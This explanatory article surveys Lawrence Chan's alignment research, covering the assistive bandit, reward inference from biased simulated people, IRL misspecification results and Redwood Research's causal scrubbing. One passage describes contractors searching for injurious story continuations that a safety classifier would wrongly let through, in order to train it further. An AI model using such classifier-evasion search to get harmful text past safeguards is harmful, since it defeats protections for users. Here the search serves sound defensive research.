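# Lawrence Chan's alignment research: from preference learning at CHAI to Redwood Research and METR

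## Inferring what people want, and the assistive bandit, 2017–2019

Lawrence Chan is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. His profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, outlines his career. He took degrees in computer science, logic and economics at the University of Pennsylvania, where he worked with the psychologist Philip Tetlock on machine learning for forecasting, and then began a doctorate at UC Berkeley under Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell. He later worked at Redwood Research on adversarial training and on how neural networks work internally, and in January 2023 he joined the group that is now METR, which measures what AI systems can do. According to his METR staff page, he was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the InterACT Lab while at Berkeley. His research there began with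 reward inference.

Reward inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. What they want is represented as a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), searches for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible. In the mid-2010s, some alignment researchers hoped to run IRL on a large record of human behaviour and then train an AI system to maximise the inferred reward.

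A person's behaviour alone is not enough to determine what they want. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise and choose well, may have no preference and climb out of habit, or may hate stairs and choose badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person plans. They also argued that favouring simple explanations does not help, because the implausible accounts are about as simple as the plausible one, and some are simpler.

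Researchers therefore have to assume a human model, an account of how people's preferences lead to their choices. The usual model is noisy rationality, which assumes that people mostly choose the best option and err at random. In its Boltzmann form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), so at β = 2 an option worth one unit more than another is about seven times as likely to be chosen. Systematic errors, such as short-sightedness, violate the assumption that people err at random.

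*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the machine as a partner rather than an observer. It describes an assistance game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming in either behaviour. The game assumes that people know what they want.

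### From an internship to a first paper

In the summer of 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at CHAI, suggested to Chan, an intern there, that they study a human who does not yet know their own preferences. For example, people often find out whether they like durian or cilantro only by eating it. Within a week, Chan had drafted a modified assistance game, "cooperative reinforcement learning", in which the human learns the reward by experiencing it while the robot tries to help.

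The game in the draft was easy to write down but hard to solve. The robot has to track the human's changing beliefs about the reward as well as the reward itself, which was the only unknown in the 2016 game. The solvers of the time worked poorly with so much hidden information, so Chan instead simulated the whole game and trained a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from step to step, to play the robot's part.

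ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the paper in April 2018. Reviewers objected that the paper proposed a very general framework but tested it mostly on one simple problem, and they asked what theorems a reader should take away. Chan and his co-authors narrowed the project to that problem, the bandit, where theorems were easier to prove. They published it at HRI 2019, a conference on human-robot interaction. Chan now regrets that the published version does not cite the 2016 assistance game.

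### One round of the game

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", and can learn their average payoffs only by trying them. Regret is the reward the player loses by not choosing the best arm every time. A player is consistent if their average regret per round shrinks to zero. Consistency is a weak standard because total regret can still grow forever. In an ordinary bandit, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds under any strategy.

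In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) divided the player's role between a human and a robot. In each round, the human suggests an arm based on the arms pulled so far and their rewards. The robot then pulls either that arm or another, and the human sees which arm it pulled and the resulting reward. The robot never sees the rewards, so it can learn about them only from the human's suggestions.

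If the human knew the payoffs and only occasionally suggested the wrong arm, the robot could pull whichever arm she had suggested most often, and total regret would stay finite however long the game ran. Proposition 4 concerns the same robot when the human is still learning. In a simple example with two arms, the human knows that one pays 0.5 but doesn't know that the other pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. She is greedy, so she tries the unknown arm once and from then on suggests whichever arm has the higher average so far. The published proof sketch doesn't specify how the robot breaks ties, so this example assumes it follows the latest suggestion. It also assumes that the first pull pays 0.

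| Round | Human suggests | Suggestions so far (unknown : known) | Robot pulls | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unknown | 1 : 0 | unknown | 0 |
| 2 | known | 1 : 1 | known, by the tie rule | 0.5 |
| 3 | known | 1 : 2 | known | 0.5 |

From then on, the human's average for the unknown arm stays at 0 because nobody pulls it again, so she keeps suggesting the known arm and the robot keeps agreeing. The pair loses 0.2 every round, which adds up to 9.8 by round 50. The first pull has a 30% chance of being unlucky, so the expected loss per round never falls to zero and the pair is inconsistent. A tie rule that favoured the unknown arm would make this outcome rarer but wouldn't prevent it, because there would still be a 9% chance of two zeros in a row, which would have the same effect.

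A purely greedy human would get stuck even without the robot, so in this example the robot merely fails to help. But if the human sometimes picks an arm at random, the robot does harm. On her own, she would keep sampling the unknown arm and discover that it is better. The robot treats her random suggestions as mistakes and overrules them, so she may never find out.

Proposition 2 gives a way to solve this problem. It applies to any human who suggests the arm with the highest average reward so far more often than any other arm. The robot sets a schedule of forced pulls in advance, which tries every arm infinitely often but ever more rarely. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm the human has suggested most often. The forced pulls give the human information, since only she sees the rewards. In the example, two forced pulls of the unknown arm that each gave a reward of 1 would raise her average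 for it to 2/3 and change her suggestion. In the long run, her averages approach the true ones, her most frequent suggestion becomes the best arm, and the share of rounds spent on exploration falls to zero.

How well a person learns alone is a poor guide to how well a robot can help them. Win-stay-lose-shift is a crude strategy for arms that pay either 1 or 0. The person suggests the last arm again if it paid 1, and otherwise suggests a different one at random. With two arms that pay off 70% and 50% of the time, a lone player who follows this strategy ends up on the worse arm in three rounds out of eight, however long they play. But because the robot knows which arm it pulled last, it can work out exactly what that arm paid from the person's next suggestion, which cleverer strategies don't allow. The robot can therefore run any bandit algorithm as if it had seen the rewards itself, so the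 pair can match the best regret possible in an ordinary bandit (Proposition 5).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had described a similar effect in 2016. In one of their examples, a human makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips, and a robot that took this for ordinary expert behaviour would make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. Making one of each is worth 0.04 less to her than making two paperclips, but if the robot interprets that choice as near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

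Proposition 6 sets a minimum on how much information the human must convey for the robot to succeed. It measures this as mutual information, the amount by which observing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the robot pulls a wrong arm with probability at most f, the human's suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits about which of the N arms is best. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how often anyone can guess correctly from weak evidence. With four arms and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 0.8 bits. With two arms the formula gives no positive minimum, so the bound is informative only when there are more than two. The bound also constrains the robot, because a human who has seen too few pulls has no information to pass on.

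### Experiments with simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested all this on bandits with four arms and 50 rounds, in which each arm paid 1 with a fixed probability drawn at random. Five learning strategies stood in for the human:

- ε-greedy suggests the best arm so far 90% of the time and otherwise a random one.
- Win-stay-lose-shift works as described above.
- Thompson sampling suggests each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence.
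- UCL (upper-credible limit) is a noisy rule that other researchers had proposed as a model of how people play bandits.
- The Gittins index is the optimal strategy for a lone player who discounts the future.

The robot was a recurrent network whose inputs were the arm it had last pulled and the human's new suggestion. Chan and his colleagues trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that makes small, repeated changes to a network so that it favours choices that led to higher reward.

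With a robot trained to assist it, win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Across variants of the learners, the assisted pair tended to have lower regret when the first five suggestions had more mutual information with the best arm (correlation −.82). Less random strategies were easier to help.

The team also measured what happens when the robot has the wrong model of the human. In this test, the robot assumed a simple form of noisy rationality, in which the human knows the payoffs and picks the best arm except for occasional random slips. The two inference columns below give the log-density that the robot's beliefs assign to the true payoffs after five suggestions, on a scale where its initial beliefs score 0. The other two columns give the change in total reward compared with having no robot.

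| Simulated human | Inference, correct model | Inference, noisy rationality | Reward change, correct model | Reward change, noisy rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| UCL | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

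A negative inference score means that the robot would have done better to ignore the suggestions. Chan and colleagues name two learners that score below zero when the robot has the wrong model, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, but their figures show that UCL does too. Oddly, UCL is also the only learner that the robot still helps when it has the wrong model. Perhaps UCL's choices are so noisy that merely steadying them helps. The Gittins player loses a little even when the robot has the correct model, which the team attributed to imperfect training of the network.

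The robot's usefulness also depends on which kind of learner it is trained to expect. A robot trained for Thompson sampling left the ε-greedy human 2.18 worse off, while one trained for ε-greedy also helped humans who used win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling and UCL.

In a variant of the game, the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets the human pull one. The trained robots acted in three phases. They first pulled the arms evenly so that the human could learn the payoffs, then watched her choose, then pulled the arm they inferred was her favourite. The first phase disappeared when the team trained robots to expect a human who already knew the payoffs.

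None of these experiments involved real people, and the bandit's environment does not change. Giles and Chan (2020) studied changing environments in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, again in simulation. On a small grid, an observer who mistook a learner for a fixed, noisily rational agent gave the true reward a final probability barely above the initial 4%. They also found cases in which a learner reveals more than someone with settled habits. If an action yields an apple or a banana purely by chance, a settled agent's choice shows nothing about its taste in fruit, but a learner reveals its preference by repeating the action after the fruit it likes and switching after the other.

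### Chan's review, and later attempts to scale assistance games

In a public review in 2026, Chan still agreed with the paper's core idea that people often learn their preferences by experience and that a machine that ignores this can go wrong. He considered Proposition 4 the main result and now found Proposition 5, which the paper had presented as surprising, fairly obvious. He mainly complained that the setting might be too simple to be interesting. He also thought that training a network by brute force had avoided the question of how to build human learning into a usable algorithm, and he would have preferred one small application to real human data over several of the theorems.

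He added that almost nobody in AI safety had built on the work, because assistance games never caught on. By 2022 the default was a much cruder method, which trained a model of human preferences and then trained a network against it, with no human acting alongside the network. He thought assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory.

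Early results on scale support him. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation needed to solve an assistance game by an exponential factor. They modified the Bellman update, the rule that sets a state's value to the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Their method relies on the human being fully informed, which is not the case in Chan's version.

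The best evidence against Chan comes from *AssistanceZero* (2025), in which Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built a Minecraft assistant that helps a player construct a house from a plan the assistant cannot see. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. They first tried a recurrent network trained with PPO, the combination Chan had used, and it contributed nothing to the house. They argue that PPO had to learn how to guess the plan and how to act on the guess at the same time, from a very noisy signal. AssistanceZero separates these tasks by using one network to predict the plan and the player's next moves, and a tree search to choose actions based on those predictions. This assistant built 27% of the house and cut a simulated player's actions from 200 to 158. Sixteen real players rated a version of it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness,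 compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

The same experiments support Chan's warning about human models. Assistants trained with rational or Boltzmann-rational simulated players did worst, and the best assistant was trained with a simulated player that combined imitation of real people with planning. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for chatbots in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained language-model assistants against simulated users whose aims the assistant could not see, then tested them on 283 people. Training against a model told to play a user gave no measurable gain, as people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time. When the simulator was fitted to real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

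Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched how to train language models through assistance games. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the framework to language-model agents without solving the full game, noting that existing solvers cannot handle natural language. Their agent looks one step ahead and asks the user a question only when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the drawback of asking. On a household planning test, it satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, against 44% for an agent fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions.

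Newer theory also supports both sides. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In the long run, the person and the assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve the hard problems in the class NP. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), including Dragan, avoided the problem in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* by training assistants to increase a person's ability to bring about changes, without estimating the person's reward.

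Assistance games have outgrown toy problems, but they rely on heavy approximation, and their human models work best when they come from data. In all the large systems described here, however, the simulated or real user knows the goal from the start. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) returns to the human who is still learning. This theoretical paper from Berkeley, with Russell as a co-author, names the assistive bandit as its closest predecessor, but its machine watches the learner without helping. If the machine can assume only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero, it can discover which action is best, but no method can guarantee that it will recover how much the learner values the others.

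## Reward inference from irrational people, 2020–2021

People also make systematic mistakes about things they have known for years. For example, they put off work that matters to them or overrate their chances in a gamble. Chan studied such biases with Dragan and Andrew Critch, another Berkeley researcher, in *Human irrationality* (2021). The three expected biases to make reward inference harder, but they found that a biased person can reveal more about what they want than a perfectly rational one, as long as the machine has the right model of human behavior. With the wrong model, the machine may do worse than if it had inferred nothing.

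### Biases as changes to one equation

Psychologists and economists have described a great many biases, some in equations and some only in words. To compare them, Chan and his co-authors wrote each one as a change to the Bellman update, which a rational person could use to work out how good each state is:

V_new(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V_old(s′) ]

Here s is the person's current state, a is an action and s′ is a state it might lead to. The immediate reward is r, and V_old(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The sum weights each possible next state by its probability P, and the max picks the action with the highest total. After enough repetitions the values settle, and a rational person then takes the best action in every state.

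Each part of the equation can go wrong in its own way:

| Part changed | Bias | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|
| max | Boltzmann noise | Better actions become more likely, but not certain |
| P | Illusion of control | They misjudge how predictable the world is |
| P | Optimism or pessimism | They overrate the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| r | Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than gains, and large amounts feel smaller than they are |
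| The sum of r and future value | Attention to peaks | They care about the best moment, not the total |
| γ | Myopia | They give too little weight to the future |

Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength. For the illusion of control, the person replaces every probability P with Pⁿ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At n = 2, an 80% chance looks like 94%. For optimism, they multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale. At ω = 1, if two equally likely outcomes differ in value by 1, the better one seems 73% likely. Loss aversion follows prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. A gain of r feels like log(1 + r), and a loss of the same size feels like −c log(1 + r). At c = 2, a gain of 10 feels like 2.4 and a loss of 10 feels like −4.8.

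Myopia came in three versions. One lowered γ, one let the person plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and one used hyperbolic discounting, which is steep for the near future and less so for the far future.

### Simulated people and random worlds

Chan and colleagues studied only simulated people. Real people have a mixture of biases, some still unknown, so researchers cannot give a volunteer a single bias at a chosen strength. They also cannot check an inferred reward function against a real person's actual one. Asking the person, or working it out from their behaviour, would require assumptions about the biases under study.

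The machine began with a list of possible reward functions and observed the simulated person's actions. After each action, it used Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the rewards that made the action likely and lower the rest. The worlds were small enough to do this exactly, so any remaining uncertainty came from the behaviour and not from an approximate algorithm.

The score was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the machine assigned to the true reward after observing the human's behaviour. Lower is better. Certainty in the true reward scores 0, and a probability of 50% scores 0.69. If the machine has the correct human model, its average log loss equals its initial uncertainty minus the mutual information between the reward and the observed behaviour. In that case, a lower loss means that the behaviour contained more information about the reward.

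The team generated 20 random worlds, each with 10 states and two actions, and each action led randomly to one of two states. In each world, leaving any of three states earned a reward, and each state's reward could take four values, which made 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. Guessing uniformly among the 64 gives a log loss of 4.16. The machine inferred the reward from 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior.

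With enough steps, every type of bias except the one from prospect theory had at least one strength at which the machine learned more than it did from a rational person. After 30 steps, the most informative person was an optimist with ω = 3.16, who sees a 50% chance of the better of two outcomes one unit apart as 96%. The illusion of control at n = 0.1 came second, and Boltzmann noise at β = 10 came third. At n = 0.1, the bias is really the opposite of an illusion of control, because an 80% chance looks like 53%.

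Many other bias strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The team chose the best strength for each bias after seeing the results. This is enough to prove that informative biases exist, but it doesn't show whether real people's biases are close to those strengths.

A second test, on a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice, gave similar results and shows the reason more clearly. The grid had holes that cost 10 points and two rewards of unknown size. Suppose the larger reward is worth 4 and the smaller one is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person takes the detour around the hole to the larger reward in both cases, so their route does not show what the smaller one is worth. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so they earn less, but their route reveals its value.

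### The driving test

The team then simulated a driver trying to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The four possible reward functions differed only in how much the driver cared about keeping to a target speed. The driver planned a few steps ahead, took the first step and planned again. A shorter planning horizon meant a more myopic driver.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Equivalent probability on the true reward | Similarity of recovered to true reward |
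|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 |

Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives a log loss of 1.386, so the most far-sighted driver revealed almost nothing about its reward. It merged between the two cars whatever the reward was. At horizons of 3 and 5, a driver who cared enough about speed instead went off the road to overtake the front car. If this difference split the four rewards cleanly, the log loss would be 0.693 for two pairs and 0.824 for one and three. Both values are very close to the figures in the table, so the whole gain probably comes from this one visible difference in behaviour.

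The last column comes from a second inference method, which looks for a single best-fitting reward function. These results may overstate how well the method works, because the team started its search at the true reward to keep it from getting stuck. In both tests, the team also gave the machine the driver's exact planning horizon.

### Why mistakes carry information

Proposition 2 gives the simplest case in which an irrational person's choices reveal more about reward than a rational person's. One action gives an unknown positive reward, r, and the other gives none. A rational person always takes the first, so an observer learns nothing about the size of r. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−r)), which is 73% when r is 1 and 88% when r is 2. Each value of r gives a different probability, so anyone who knew the exact probability could work out r, however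 many possible values it had.

The theorem is about the person's whole policy, meaning the exact probability of every choice, but an observer sees only some choices. If the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 2, a single choice provides about 0.03 of the 1 bit needed to tell which it is. Over 100 choices, the person would take the worse action about 27 times if the gap is 1 and 12 times if it is 2, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Larger gaps are much harder to distinguish. A person takes the worse action about once in 8,100 choices at a gap of 9 and about once in 22,000 at a gap of 10, so an observer would almost certainly see no difference in 30 steps.

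The size of the gap matters when conditions change. If they stay the same, the first action is always better, and a machine could simply copy the person. But suppose the first action now works only 40% of the time and gives a reward of −1 whenever it fails. If success is worth 2, the action is still worth trying, with an average reward of 0.2. If success is worth 1, the average is −0.2, and the person would do better to leave it alone. The appendix of *Human irrationality* generalizes this example, proving that in some cases only the Boltzmann chooser reveals enough for a machine to act well in new conditions.

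Work on the assistive bandit had already shown that informative behaviour can be more useful to a robot than optimal behaviour, and Giles and Chan had found cases in which a learner reveals more than someone with settled habits. More recently, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a machine can recover the whole reward function from a learner who follows the Boltzmann rule, with an error that depends on how often the learner visits each state. They cautioned that to follow the rule perfectly, a person would have to know the exact value of every action, which people with limited time and attention do not. The same caution applies to Proposition 2.

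Chan and his co-authors suggested that people could be trained to act myopically when demonstrating a task to a robot, but they did not test this with real people.

### The cost of the wrong human model

All these gains depend on the machine having a correct model of the person's bias and its strength. Chan and his co-authors next had the machine infer rewards from the same biased people under the standard assumption of noisy rationality, with β = 10. In the random worlds, its log loss rose so much that in some cases it did worse than its initial guess. This increase was far larger than any difference between correctly modelled biases. The driving test gave a similar result.

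In the ice grid, for example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the nearby reward because they never consider the distant one. A machine that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be worth much more. Rohin Shah, another CHAI researcher, described the general problem in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan: when people make the same mistake every time, noisy rationality can explain it only as an unlikely series of random errors, so the machine infers that they wanted the result. He still thought noisy rationality was a reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and makes better actions more likely.

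Setting β = 10 probably made the outcome worse. At that value, the model predicts that a person will choose an option worth one unit more about 22,000 times as often as the alternative, so a single systematic mistake counts as very strong evidence. A machine that also estimated β could attribute some mistakes to noise and would be less confident in its wrong answers.

A rough idea of the person's bias was often enough to avoid most of the damage. When the machine assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it usually did much better than when it assumed the person was noisily rational. It also did better when it mistook one kind of myopia for another, such as a short planning horizon for a low γ, or the reverse. But Chan and colleagues concluded that the machine needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

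### Learning the biases from data

If nobody can write down the right human model, a machine might learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans and then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out without further assumptions. Shah's team assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the machine is given the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

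They tested 12 simulated people on 14 × 14 grids. Six were optimal or had a bias such as myopia or overconfidence, and the other six were the same people with Boltzmann noise added. Each score below is the share of the maximum reward that a machine would earn if it planned perfectly for the reward it had inferred.

| Method | Average over all 12 people | For the optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% |
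| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Neural planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner, assumes no bias | 71.9% | 98.1% |

Learning the planner without any known rewards also worked, with average scores of 85–86%, but only if the team first trained the network to plan optimally. Without that step the score was close to zero, because the network could not distinguish a person who pursues a goal well from one who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible.

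Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the biases was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural one. They based this on the optimal person, for whom the exact planner's assumption is correct. Their full results are more favorable to learning, since the exact planner did worse than the learned planners across all 12 people and scored only 9% for the person whose sole flaw was Boltzmann noise. Shah's team attributed the modest gains to the neural planner being weaker than exact planning. Chan and his co-authors instead gave their machine a perfect human model, to show how much there was to gain.

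Shah's team recommended combining data with what is already known about human biases. Laidlaw and colleagues later did something similar for their Minecraft assistant, using a simulated player that combined planning with imitation of real people.

### Small errors in the human model

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two results that point in opposite directions. The first is that, in any world with a continuous range of actions and for any set of observed choices, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have a reward very different from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour at precisely the observed actions, which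 is unlikely to happen by accident.

The second result rules out such people by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which roughly means that it has a single peak. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, making chocolate more rewarding should never switch their preference to vanilla. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the error in the human model, where c measures how sharply curved the function is. The model's error is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the person's true behaviour.

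Hong's team also collected data from ten people who steered a simulated lunar lander, with the position of the landing pad as the unknown reward. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team trained a network to imitate them and blended it in varying proportions with a model of a near-optimal player. The inferred position became more accurate as the imitation's share of the blend increased. This is an easy version of the problem, because every change to the blend moved it directly towards the correct model of the players.

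Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measured the error in a reward function from 0 to 1, where 0 means that it correctly ranks all ways of behaving and 0.5 means that it is almost unrelated to the true one. They proved that, for all the standard human models, if the machine is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the world, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

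The reason is that different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. If every state s has an arbitrary score Φ(s), we can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ without changing what a person with discount factor γ does, because the discounted additions cancel out along any path, apart from a constant set by the starting point. If a machine assumes γ = 0.91, a reward with these additions therefore fits the person's behaviour as well as the same reward without them. But if the person's true γ is 0.90, an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′) remains at every step. With scores around 1,000, that is about 10 points a step, enough to outweigh real rewards of 1 or 2.

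Hong's team, by contrast, had proved that a small error in the discount factor has only a proportionally small effect. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about which rewards are possible. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan assumed that only one reward fits the data, and in their experiments it was a single number, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate allowed any reward function and required a guarantee that holds even for the worst one. Chan's experiments, with at most 64 candidates, resemble Hong's. His encouraging finding about roughly correct models may therefore depend on building most of what a person could want into the machine beforehand.

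Skalse and Abate agree with Chan about the value of noise. They found that Boltzmann-rational behaviour leaves less doubt about the reward than optimal behaviour does, as long as the machine uses the reward in the world where it watched the person. In a new world, even Boltzmann-rational behaviour may not reveal enough about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2025) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that, for people who discount hyperbolically, IRL generally cannot even identify the best course of action. Chan found hyperbolic discounters informative at some strengths of discounting, but his machine only had to choose from a short list of rewards.

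The same difficulties affect the preference models now used to train chatbots. These models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines what happens when raters do not pay full attention and fall back on habits. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and raters pay half as much attention when they compare A with C. The gaps inferred from their choices are 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 1 instead of 2 between A and C, so no single set of scores fits all three.

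A consistent habit is harder to notice. If raters always favour concise answers or familiar formats, the Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices perfectly, but the inferred reward will include the habit. A different kind of reward model would not solve the problem, because without further assumptions, many combinations of reward, attention and habit explain the same choices equally well.

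## Redwood Research and causal scrubbing, 2022

In 2022 Chan worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, where he switched from studying people's hidden preferences to studying the reliability and inner workings of neural networks.

One project tried to make a language model so reliable that nobody could find a failure. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (May 2022), Daniel Ziegler, Seraphina Nix, Chan and colleagues used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophes. One model continued short stories, and a second, the classifier, rejected continuations in which somebody got hurt. Contractors searched for injurious text that the classifier would let through, and the team trained the classifier on what they found. Afterwards the contractors took about twice as long to find a new failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with a software tool to help and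 44 instead of 20 without it. On ordinary text, however, the classifier failed about as often as before. Later that year the team wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive.

### What counts as a correct explanation

Chan's other subject at Redwood was mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the algorithms inside a trained neural network. By 2022 researchers had published several such explanations, but each team had its own way of checking them. A reader had to understand both the network and the explanation in depth to judge whether the evidence was convincing. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed a common test that a computer could run on almost any explanation. The post lists its eight authors alphabetically, so Chan being listed first does not show that he led the work.

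As a network processes an input, each of its components produces numbers called activations. The network's computational graph has a node for each computation and an arrow wherever one computation feeds into another. In causal scrubbing, an explanation is a second, usually much smaller graph whose nodes stand for things a person can understand, such as "the first number is above 3". The researcher matches each of these nodes to a node in the network. Every arrow in the explanation must also exist in the network, and the researcher assumes that any unmatched part of the network is irrelevant to the behaviour being explained. The researcher does not have to specify how the activations encode the information.

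Researchers usually checked whether a component was irrelevant by setting its activations to zero, or to their average, and seeing whether the network still worked. Both methods can put the network into a state that never normally occurs. If a component outputs 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, a value it never outputs. Redwood's team preferred resampling ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its activation on a different, randomly chosen input. The component still outputs 1 or −1, but its output no longer depends on the current input.

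### The algorithm

Redwood Research illustrated the method with a network that receives three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. Under the proposed explanation, component A indicates only whether the first number is above 3, and component B indicates only whether the second is. Component D combines them to determine whether at least one of the two numbers is above 3. Component C also feeds into D, but C and the third number are assumed to be irrelevant.

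If the explanation is right about A, we can take its activation on an input that starts with 5 and replace it with its activation on an input that starts with 8. Both numbers are above 3, so the output should stay the same. If it changes, the explanation has left something out. Perhaps A also passes on how large the number is.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all at once, working backwards from the output. One run might go like this:

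1. Draw a reference input at random, such as (5, 6, 7) with the label "true".
2. For D, draw an input that agrees with the reference on whether at least one of the first two numbers is above 3, such as (2, 9, 1).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (2, 9, 1) on whether the first number is above 3, such as (1, 4, 8). For B, draw one that agrees with (2, 9, 1) on the second number, such as (0, 5, 2).
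4. For C, draw any input at all. Do the same for the numbers that A and B are supposed to ignore.
5. Compute A, B and C from these inputs, pass the results to D, and compare the network's prediction with the reference's label.

A now receives a 1 instead of a 5, and B a 5 instead of a 6. If the explanation is correct, the network should do as well as before, because at least one of the two numbers is above 3. In a deeper network, the procedure repeats step 3 at every level until it reaches the input.

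After many runs, the team computes the network's average loss, a measure of its prediction error, and converts it into a score:

score = (baseline loss − loss after scrubbing) / (baseline loss − original loss)

For a whole network, the baseline is the loss after randomly shuffling its outputs among the inputs. An explanation scores 100% if it preserves the network's normal performance and 0% if it does no better than shuffling. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%.

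Requiring exact agreement causes practical problems. If a component carries a continuous quantity, causal scrubbing will not swap 0.50 for 0.51, even though a researcher might consider them equivalent. Some explanations also require a replacement that the data do not contain, since only one text in a large collection may have, for example, a particular name at the same three positions.

### Balanced brackets

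The team first applied the test to a small network that classified sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The network was a transformer, the type behind modern language models. It had three layers, each with two attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. It correctly classified 99.99% of randomly generated sequences.

A sequence is balanced if it has the same number of opening and closing brackets and never closes a bracket that is not open. Based on earlier work, the team believed that two heads checked the count and a third checked the nesting. Testing this explanation raised the loss from 0.0003 to about 0.53. Shuffling the outputs gave a loss of 4.30, so the score was (4.30 − 0.53) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 88%.

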